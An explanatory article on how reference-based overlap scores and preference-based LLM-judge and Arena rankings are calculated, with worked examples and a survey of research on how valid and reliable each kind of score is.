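# Reference-based and preference-based scores for language model outputs: how valid each is

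## What the two kinds of score measure, and what would make them valid

Reference-based and preference-based scores are the two usual ways to rate the text a language model writes. A reference-based score compares the output with a reference, an answer usually written or approved by a person. A preference-based score comes from asking a person, or another language model, which of two outputs for the same input is better. Developers use both to choose between models and report progress, so it matters whether a higher score means better text.

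The number of acceptable answers depends a good deal on the task. If a law firm wants the termination date from a contract, only the date the contract gives is correct, however it is written. If two good editors each summarise a news article in three sentences, they will choose different words and probably different details, so many summaries are acceptable, though many more are not. The request "help me write a letter to my landlord" has no fixed answer, because the tenant may want a repair, a lower rent or a way out of the lease, and a sensible reply might ask which.

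For the contract, a reference works well. Exact match gives the output a score of 1 if it equals the reference after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capital letters, and 0 otherwise. For the article, many summaries would be acceptable and the reference is only one of them, so researchers usually measure partial similarity. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known overlap scores, measure how many words or n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) the output shares with the reference. For the letter, any reference is one writer's guess at what the tenant wanted. A pairwise judgement needs no reference, because the evaluator reads two letters and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the evaluator is a language model prompted to evaluate other models' outputs, researchers call it an LLM judge.

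### Two separate choices

The contrast between "reference-based" and "preference-based" combines two separate decisions. One is whether the evaluator sees a reference, and the other is whether it returns a similarity, a rating of one output, or a choice between two. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe LLM judges as taking outputs singly, in pairs or in longer lists, with the reference optional in each case. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise treats a reference answer as an optional addition to a pairwise prompt.

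| What the evaluator returns | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Exact match on the contract date; ROUGE on the news summary | Not possible, because there is no answer to compare with |
| Rating of one output | A judge grades a summary from 1 to 5 with the reference summary beside it | A reader grades the clarity of a letter from 1 to 5 |
| Choice between two outputs | A judge reads a reference summary, then picks the better of two others | A tenant picks the better of two letters |

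Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested judges that see a reference while comparing two outputs. They took five datasets in which people had marked the better output of each pair, and counted how often 11 openly available models picked the same one. The judges matched the human choice on an average of 73.7% of pairs with the researchers' own reference-free prompt, and 79.1% with a reference and instructions on how to use it. The instructions seem to matter, since a reference raised agreement by only about two points with two older prompts. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, supplied the references, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge.

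One of their prompts, which told the judge to pick the output more similar to the reference, reached 77.7%. The judge compares two outputs, but the resulting score measures similarity to a given text. The prompt is therefore a better guide to what a score measures than the label "preference-based".

### Closeness, preference and quality

An overlap score measures how close an output is to a particular reference text. It is a valid measure of quality only if greater similarity to the reference means a better output, an assumption that Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, identify behind the whole approach. But "the minister did not resign" shares nearly all its words with "the minister did resign", while a faithful paraphrase may share very few. The reference may also be wrong. If an annotator copied a contract's signing date instead of its termination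 date, a model that finds the termination date scores 0. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of evaluation in natural language generation (NLG), adds that language models now sometimes write better than people do, and that comparing such a text with a human-written reference makes little sense.

A pairwise judgement records which of two outputs a particular judge preferred. A letter to a landlord may win because it is firm and cites a statute, even if the statute does not exist. If both letters are useless, the better one still wins. A tenant, a housing lawyer and an LLM judge may well choose differently. Neither a preference-based nor a reference-based score establishes by itself that an output is correct or would help anyone.

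### Validity and reliability

A score is valid to the degree that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of the quality in question, and reliable to the degree that repeating the measurement gives the same result. Both terms come from psychological and educational testing, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applied them to scores for generated text. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct validity" for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what a researcher wants to measure. Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted. For example, ROUGE might be a fair measure of whether a summary covers the same content as the reference but a poor measure of whether the summary is true.

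To check whether a score is valid, researchers first have to define the quality it is meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, uses a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a "good letter". The second is the systematized concept, the definition a researcher settles on. This might be that the letter describes the defect, asks for a repair by a certain day and contains no false legal claims. The third is the indicator, or measuring instrument, which here is the judge, and the fourth is the scores it produces. A measurement is valid when the scores support conclusions about the systematized concept. If the prompt is only "which letter is better?", it doesn't include a systematized concept, and the judge has to supply its own definition.

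Chehbouni and colleagues connect reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, which is a problem of reliability. Systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, which is a problem of validity, and repeating the measurement won't reveal it. The contract with the mistaken reference is a simple example, because an exact-match program will wrongly score the same output 0 every time.

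In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the formatting, did not change the correct verdict. Others did, such as removing a hedge or widening "in this basin" to "in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The researchers set the cut-offs so that the judges kept their verdicts on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the seven judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Keeping a verdict under rewording is a stricter test than repeating it on identical text, but these judges would have passed a test of stability alone. A judge that always returns the same verdict is perfectly stable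 but detects no changes, and the paper proves that, in general, stability sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for sensitivity.

Agreement between judges can mislead in the same way. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several language models decide whether a summary's content was attributable to its source article, and compared their answers with human labels. Two of the models agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while the human raters agreed on 73%. The models' accuracy against the human labels ranged from about 70% to 74%. Because there were only two possible answers, these figures imply that the two models both contradicted the human label on at least a fifth of the summaries. Some of those labels may be wrong, given how often the raters disagreed, but the two models' agreement is not evidence that they were right.

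Human judgement is the usual standard for checking these scores, but it has faults of its own. Early studies of LLM judges mostly relied on convergent validity, which means treating a new score as valid if it correlates with an established measure of the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the established measure may not be valid either. They also found that studies using the same human ratings did not always ask the judge the same question. Of three studies that tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a summarisation benchmark, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own.

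### Single outputs and whole systems

A researcher can check a score at item level, on single outputs, or at system level, on the averages and rankings of whole systems. A score can rank systems correctly despite many errors at item level. Suppose system A writes a better summary than system B for 70% of articles, and a judge picks the wrong summary at random 30% of the time. A then wins 58% of the verdicts on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Over a thousand articles the judge will almost certainly rank A first, although nearly a third of its verdicts are wrong. Averaging helps here only because the errors are random. If the judge favours long summaries and B writes longer ones, the judge may rank B first, and adding more articles would make that wrong ranking appear more certain.

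According to Oliva and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE were originally validated at system level. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by win rate (the share of pairwise judgements each one wins), was also validated at system level. Those studies do not directly support using the scores to decide whether one particular summary is good.

Research on these scores often uses two statistics. Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. With no ties, it is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance.

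Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score substantially. For their survey of evaluation practice, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check whether papers name the quality that each of their metrics measures. The annotators agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa was 0.49, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement.

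### How often researchers use each kind of score

Automatic scores were common long before LLM judges. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) cites an estimate that up to 60% of text-generation research from 2012 to 2015 relied on them. The broadest count for recent years is a survey by Yang and colleagues, who collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, used language models to extract the evaluation methods, and kept 3,334 papers on 30 text-generation tasks. In a sample of 110 papers, the extraction matched human readers 95% of the time on whether a paper used an LLM judge and 90% on whether it used human evaluation.

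The share of papers using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. These trends don't by themselves show that judges are replacing people, because after adjustment for year, task and venue, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one.

The older scores are still common. About 95% of papers report some automatic metric. BLEU appeared in 88.6% of translation papers in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025, and exact match appeared in 27.1% of question-answering papers in 2025. Authors seldom justify their choice of metric. The two annotators read 50 papers and agreed that the text named the quality being scored for only 21% of the metrics. The figure was 12% for BLEU and 11% for ROUGE.

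Yang and colleagues' survey found 254 papers that compared an LLM judge with human judgements. The survey's headline figure of "fewer than 8%" is the share of all 3,334 papers (7.6%), most of which used no judge. Of the 679 papers that did use one, 37.4% made the comparison. Most of these papers therefore still reported no such check, and Reiter makes the same complaint about the field. In 70 papers that people read by hand, judges had moderately high median correlations with humans on overall quality, but medians near or below 0.4 on fluency and coherence.

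Of the three example tasks, the survey covers only summarisation well, which accounts for 22.0% of its papers. Dialogue accounts for 26.1%, translation for 25.4% and question answering for 13.9%. LLM judges are also used unevenly across tasks, and hardly any translation papers used them before 2025. The survey excludes named entity recognition, the task closest to extracting a date from a contract, on the grounds that it generates no new text. It also excludes instruction following, the category that includes the landlord letter. A separate count of 131 instruction-following papers found accuracy in 41% of them, win rate in 28% and ROUGE in 16%.

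Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced benchmarks for language models, including many with exam questions or multiple-choice items. Of these papers, 81.3% used exact match for at least some of the scoring, 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact match is easier to defend on questions with one right answer than on summaries or letters, but even among these papers, only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

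## How overlap scores are calculated

Overlap scores differ mainly in what they divide the number of shared words or n-grams by, and in how much matching word order raises the score.

### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed a cheap substitute for human evaluations of machine translation, which could take months. It assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation.

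BLEU starts with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can be high even when the output only repeats a common word. In the paper's example, the output is "the the the the the the the" and one of the two references is "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in a reference, so plain precision is 7/7. To prevent this, BLEU clips each word's count at the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs at most twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

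A program repeats this calculation for sequences of two, three and four words, so the score depends on word order as well as word choice. In another of the paper's examples, a good translation of a Chinese sentence matches 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 word pairs. A clumsy translation of the same sentence matches 8 of its 14 words but only 1 of its 13 word pairs.

BLEU combines the four precisions by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Papineni and colleagues chose it because precision falls roughly exponentially as the word sequences get longer. The single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average.

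Precision alone favours very short outputs. The output "of the" has perfect precision against a set of references 16 to 18 words long. Recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, would catch this, but it works badly when there are several references. If they are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the highest recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU uses a brevity penalty (BP) instead:

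BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for n = 1 to 4, c is the total length of the outputs, and r is the total length of the references, using only the reference closest in length to the output for each sentence. For an output of only "of the", r/c is 16/2 and the penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.001. Outputs that are too long need no separate penalty, because their extra words already lower precision. The score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

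All these quantities are totals for a whole test set. The program divides the clipped matches from all sentences by the total number of n-grams, rather than averaging sentence scores. Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU to be wrong about individual sentences. For example, a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses credit if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". Over many sentences, and with references in different styles, such mismatches should affect all systems about equally. In their test on five sets of translations, the pooled scores followed human ratings closely.

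### ROUGE

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries, and it is still the usual overlap score for them. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects summarisation scores, found ROUGE in 79% of recent summarisation papers. A summary can fail by leaving things out, so the original version emphasised recall. Many researchers now report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. If m is the number of shared n-grams, clipped as in BLEU, then for ROUGE-N:

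recall = m / (number of n-grams in the reference)

precision = m / (number of n-grams in the output)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts word pairs. Researchers report them separately, where BLEU would multiply them together.

ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides this length by the number of words in each text. "Mortality did not reduce the drug" contains the same six words as "the drug did not reduce mortality", so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 1. The longest common subsequence is "did not reduce", so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0.5.

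### Exact match and token F1

The usual definitions of overlap scores for short answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. Its two scores, exact match and token F1, ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of outputs that equal any of the reference answers. Token F1 applies the ROUGE-1 F1 calculation to the remaining words, regardless of their order. The output for each question is scored against every reference answer, and the highest scores are averaged over all questions.

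Suppose the reference answer for a contract's end date is "31 March 2027". The output "March 31, 2027" gets an exact match of 0 and a token F1 of 1, because word order doesn't count in token F1. The output "the contract ends on 31 March 2027" gets 0 and 0.67, because three of the six words left after removing "the" are not in the reference. The output "31 March 2026" gives the wrong year but gets the same scores as that correct answer, because two of its three words match.

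People lose marks in this way too. *SQuAD* scored one person's answer to each question against other people's answers, and found an exact match of 77.0% and a token F1 of 86.8%. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", rather than real disagreement. Even a perfect system is therefore unlikely to reach 100% on either score.

### A worked example

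Suppose the reference is "the drug did not reduce mortality". Output A, "the drug did reduce mortality", is then false, and output B, "deaths were no lower in patients given it", is true.

All five of A's words occur in the six-word reference, so precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.91. Three of A's four word pairs ("the drug", "drug did" and "reduce mortality") are among the reference's five, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.67. A's words are also in the same order as in the reference, so the longest common subsequence is all five words and ROUGE-L F1 is again 0.91. B shares no words with the reference, because a program treats "no" and "not" as different words.

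| Score | A (false) | B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU on this sentence alone, unsmoothed | 0 | 0 |

BLEU gives A a score of zero because no four-word sequence in A occurs in the reference, not because A lacks the word "not". A's clipped precisions for sequences of one to four words are 5/5, 3/4, 1/3 and 0/2. BLEU takes their geometric mean, which is zero whenever any term is zero. The output "this drug did not lower mortality" is true and differs from the reference by only two words, but it scores zero for the same reason.

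Papineni and colleagues knew of this problem and considered it harmless, since a test set of reasonable size will almost always contain some four-word match. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) describes BLEU as a corpus-level metric by definition. To get a BLEU score for one sentence, researchers have to smooth it by replacing the zero with a small value, and the score depends heavily on how they do this. If the program counts the missing four-word match as 0.1 of a match, A scores 0.27. If it adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every n above 1, A scores 0.49 and B still scores zero.

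Pooling also removes the zero. Suppose the test set has one more sentence, "side effects were mild in both groups", and the system reproduces its reference word for word. The pooled precisions are 12/12, 9/10, 6/8 and 4/6, the brevity penalty is 0.92, and BLEU is 0.75. Averaging the two sentence scores would give 0.50. The pooled score is more stable, but it does not show that one of the system's two sentences reverses a medical finding.

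### What a high score assumes

Anyone who uses these scores to measure quality has to assume that shared words indicate shared meaning, that the reference is good, and that it represents the range of acceptable answers.

The drug example shows that an output can score high with the wrong meaning or low with the right one. This can happen with other sentences too, because most of these scores give every word the same weight. "Drug did not reduce mortality" also gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.91, so omitting "the" lowers the score exactly as much as omitting "not".

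In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) calculated how many ways a translation could be rearranged without much change in its BLEU score. Their example was a machine-translated sentence of 18 tokens, including punctuation. Ten of its 17 adjacent word pairs occurred in at least one of four references. Cutting the sentence at the other seven pairs leaves eight pieces, which can go in any order without losing a match because BLEU ignores where in a sentence a match occurs. That makes 8!, or 40,320, arrangements with about the same score, most of them gibberish. The number shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference, so the problem is worst for poor translations.

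The same paper also gives an example from a 2005 translation evaluation, which is more typical than deliberately scrambled sentences. Two systems translated a sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference. The first output matched 27 words and 10 four-word sequences in the references, and the second matched 24 and 12, so BLEU would give them similar scores. Two judges rated how much of the meaning each output conveyed on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the first 3 and 2 and the second 5 and 4. The second output had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for a synonym unless some reference contains it.

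A better human translation can be a worse reference for an overlap score. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) scored one set of English-to-Czech machine translations against four human translations of the same news texts. On a scale of 0 to 100, average BLEU was 24.2 against the weakest human translation, from an ordinary agency, 37.1 against one from a high-quality agency, and only 27.3 against the most careful one, by academic specialists. The specialists had restructured sentences to read as natural Czech, while the machine translations stayed closer to the English.

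A higher average BLEU score does not mean that the reference is better. When translators revised the high-quality agency's text, average BLEU fell from 37.1 to 31.0, although the revised text was, if anything, a slightly better reference for telling good translations from bad across the metrics tested. BLEU scores from different reference sets are not on the same scale, and they also vary with how the software splits text into words.

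### How the number of references changes the score

When one reference can't represent all the acceptable answers, the usual remedy is to add more. In BLEU, an added reference can raise the clipped precisions but never lower them, because an output n-gram needs to match only one reference. Occasionally, though, an added reference makes the brevity penalty harsher. Papineni and colleagues scored a professional translator's work on about 500 sentences. Out of a maximum of 1, the same translations got 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. That difference of about 0.09 is nearly as large as the best machine system's entire score against two references, 0.0930.

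Summaries leave the writer even more freedom. *References Matter* used three datasets with several human summaries of each text and scored each summary against the others. On a scale of 0 to 100, ROUGE-L F1 averaged between 25 and 29. In one of the datasets, trained annotators rated the human summaries 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5 on average for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, but their average ROUGE-L was only 27.

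Differences between human summaries also affect how systems rank. The researchers drew references at random 100 times, ranked the systems each time, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the rankings agreed. With one reference per text, agreement for BLEU and ROUGE was mostly weak to moderate, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. Agreement was higher on a dataset of headline-length summaries (at most 75 characters), averaging above 0.7 for every metric. The clearest evidence comes from the 20 systems tested on news articles, since the other two datasets had only four systems each.

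Papineni and colleagues found the opposite for translation. They picked one of four references at random for each news story, and their five sets of translations kept the same order. But two of the five were by people and three by machines, with a wide gap between the two groups, so most of the order was unlikely to change. Translators also have to convey the same content, while summarisers choose what to include. A single reference is probably safer for telling a poor translation system from a good one than for ranking several similar summarisers.

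With several references, ROUGE software can report either the best match or the average. Suppose the drug example has a second reference, "patients given the drug had no fewer deaths". B shares four words with this reference, so its best ROUGE-1 F1 rises from 0 to 0.50, while A's stays at 0.91. Under averaging, A falls to 0.61 and B gets 0.25, so A, the false sentence, still scores higher. Adding references helps correct answers that were worded differently, but when the software takes the best match, it can't lower the score of a false answer that resembles an existing reference.

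In Zouhar and Bojar's data, adding references improved agreement with human judgements up to about seven references per sentence and hardly at all after that. *References Matter* found that, on news articles, ROUGE with the best-match rule needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one.

### Scores that compare meaning

BERTScore and COMET don't require the output to use the same words as the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector reflecting its context. To calculate recall, BERTScore pairs each token in the reference with the most similar token in the output, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages these similarities. It calculates precision the same way starting from the output, and F1 combines the two. This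 lets BERTScore give "consumers prefer imported cars" more credit for being close in meaning to the reference "people like foreign cars", whereas BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad". The score is still valid only if the reference is good and representative and similar vectors mean similar content. Negation is a known weakness. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) recounts a test on 20 sentence pairs in which BERTScore and a related metric gave high similarity to sentences and their negations. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained models on human judgements of translations, using the source sentence as well as the output and the reference. They expected the reference to carry the most important information, but in Zouhar and Bojar's data a version of COMET without any reference agreed with human judgements almost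 as well (a tau of 0.171) as the version with one (0.172 to 0.185, depending on the reference). COMET may therefore depend less on a good reference than BLEU does, but its validity also depends on whether the human judgements it learned from were sound and carry over to new kinds of text.

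## How pairwise preferences are turned into scores

Suppose a tenant asks two models for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and a judge, either a person or an LLM, reads both letters and picks one. A ranking combines thousands of such verdicts. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the procedure into four parts: the prompts, the judge, the type of comparison, and the aggregation method, which turns verdicts into scores. Even with the same prompts and judge, the ranking can change depending on which opponents each model is compared with and how the verdicts are aggregated.

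### One opponent or many

The design that needs fewer judgments compares every model's outputs with those of the same baseline model. Some papers call this baseline an anchor or a reference model, although nobody has approved its answers as correct.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the AlpacaEval benchmark, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo both to write the baseline answers and to judge the outputs. For each instruction, the judge sees the two outputs in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's output is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. If the probabilities are 0.9 on one instruction and 0.4 on another, the win rate is 65%, whereas counting simple wins would give 50%.

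Arena-Hard has harder prompts, taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. Version 0.1 has 500 prompts and uses an early GPT-4 as the baseline (Ayyagari, 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*). Version 2.0 has 500 difficult queries, such as software and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing requests. Its judge chooses among five verdicts, from a clear loss to a clear win, with a tie in the middle. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) counts any win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and any loss as 0, so a slight win scores the same as a clear one.

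Researchers often report MT-Bench alongside these two, but its usual score comes from an LLM judge rating each answer from 1 to 10, not from pairwise comparisons. The benchmark consists of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories.

Arena, which began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and took its present name in January 2026, compares many models with each other. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Raw win rates would not be comparable, because each model is compared with different opponents on different prompts. A model compared mostly with weak opponents would look better than it is.

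### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena solves this problem with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength, s. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

ln[P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = s_A − s_B

The left side of the second line is the log-odds of a win for A. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are ln 1.5, or 0.41. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, which is about 174. A's lead over B is then about 70 points.

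The model also predicts results for pairs that were never compared. If A beats B by 60 to 40 and B beats C by the same margin, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. That is a win rate of 69% and a lead of about 141 points.

A program estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe this as a logistic regression in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote is a row of data with 1 in the column for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all other models. The regression predicts whether the left-hand model won.

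Arena used to call the results Elo scores, but true Elo ratings change after every game, so they depend on the order of the games and on how far each result can move a rating. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports research in which Elo rankings of language models varied a good deal with such settings, which Bradley–Terry does not have.

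A hundred votes give only a rough estimate of a model's strength. If a model wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 3 to 144 points. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. The best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own. Two models whose ranges overlap count as tied.

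These intervals account for chance variation in the votes, but not for decisions about which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

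### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, because the two winning probabilities add up to 1. The usual solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If A wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, it gets 60 out of 100, and its lead is again 70 points. Dropping the ties leaves 50 wins in 80 and raises the lead to 89 points. Extended models, such as Rao–Kupper, add a threshold below which the difference is too small for the judge to notice, and treat those cases as ties. With these numbers, Rao–Kupper gives a lead of 74 points.

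None of these calculations shows why the judge called a tie. Two models that both answer "what is 2 + 2?" correctly will tie on that prompt even if one is far better at everything else. Having many easy prompts on a leaderboard will therefore bring the models' scores closer together.

### What one number per model hides

Bradley–Terry assumes that a single strength can explain all of a model's results. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. Each model has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same strength, and the formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. All three predictions are off by ten percentage points, and more votes would not help because the error comes from the assumption.

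A benchmark with a single baseline would hide the cycle completely and report a clear ranking:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 60%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, C 40% | A, B, C |
| C | B 60%, A 40% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first once, although no verdict has changed. The mix of opponents also affects a Bradley–Terry ranking here. If a site paired A with B nine times as often as either of the other pairs, A would rank first and B last. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since July 2025 the site has given less weight to battles that appear often, so that models with many votes don't dominate the calculation.

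A cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose one tenant wants a firm letter and ranks the three letters A, B, C. Another wants a short one and ranks them B, C, A, and a third wants a polite one and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three tenants prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in language models' choices arise in a similar way, because a model's answers mix several orderings that are each coherent.

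### How often LLM judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for cycles on AlpacaEval's instructions in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They took four sets of three models, showed the judge each pair of outputs in both orders, and averaged its preferences. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle, and the rate was highest for the three most similar models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. By this measure GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to guessing, since a judge that picked at random and never tied would produce cycles 25% of the time (two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles).

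Other judges have cycle rates between these figures. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long-form answers to questions. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and become more frequent with weaker judges.

Many of these cycles are connected to position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. They looked for cycles only where the judge had picked the same summary in both orders for all three pairs, and found them in at most 1.7% of such cases. But this filter removed most of the data, leaving only 117 to 161 of 800 sets of three summaries for the judges most affected by order, and these were probably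 the easier ones to rank. Position bias also doesn't explain every cycle. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped. Allowing ties made cycles more frequent in their tests.

Cycles on single prompts can disappear when results are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over all 805 instructions, showing each pair in both orders, and found no cycle between whole models. They did find smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry rule. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so under the rule GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points, some of which may be chance. A single strength per model is probably a fair summary for ranking models that are far apart, but it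 is less safe for models a few dozen Elo points apart.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only four models held the same rank in every ranking, and on average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. These figures slightly overstate the practical problem, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as having moved.

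Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a larger test on Arena-Hard v2.0, with 22 models and five LLM judges. They compared all 231 pairs of models on all 750 prompts and ranked the models with Bradley–Terry. Then they used each model in turn as the only baseline and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the full one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a Kendall's tau of 0.96, which means about 5 of the 231 pairs were ordered differently from the full ranking. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a tau of 0.82, or about 21 pairs.

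The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, and a prompt on which two models both lose doesn't help to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest figure for any baseline. If one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

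The same researchers also compared each ranking with Arena's ranking from human votes. Depending on the judge, the best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in tau, while the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. They conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as that of judge. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because the gap between best and worst will tend to be wider by chance among 22 baselines than among five judges. The poor results for very strong and very weak baselines are more convincing, since they also appeared with other judges and on AlpacaEval.

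Human votes show a similar effect. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) used 55,000 published votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models by their win rates against one fixed opponent, trying each of the ten most common models as the opponent. None of the rankings reached a tau of 0.6 with the official Bradley–Terry ranking. The lowest tau, 0.40, occurred when the opponent was the version of GPT-4 Turbo that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. Part of the disagreement must be noise, because each ranking used only a fraction of the votes.

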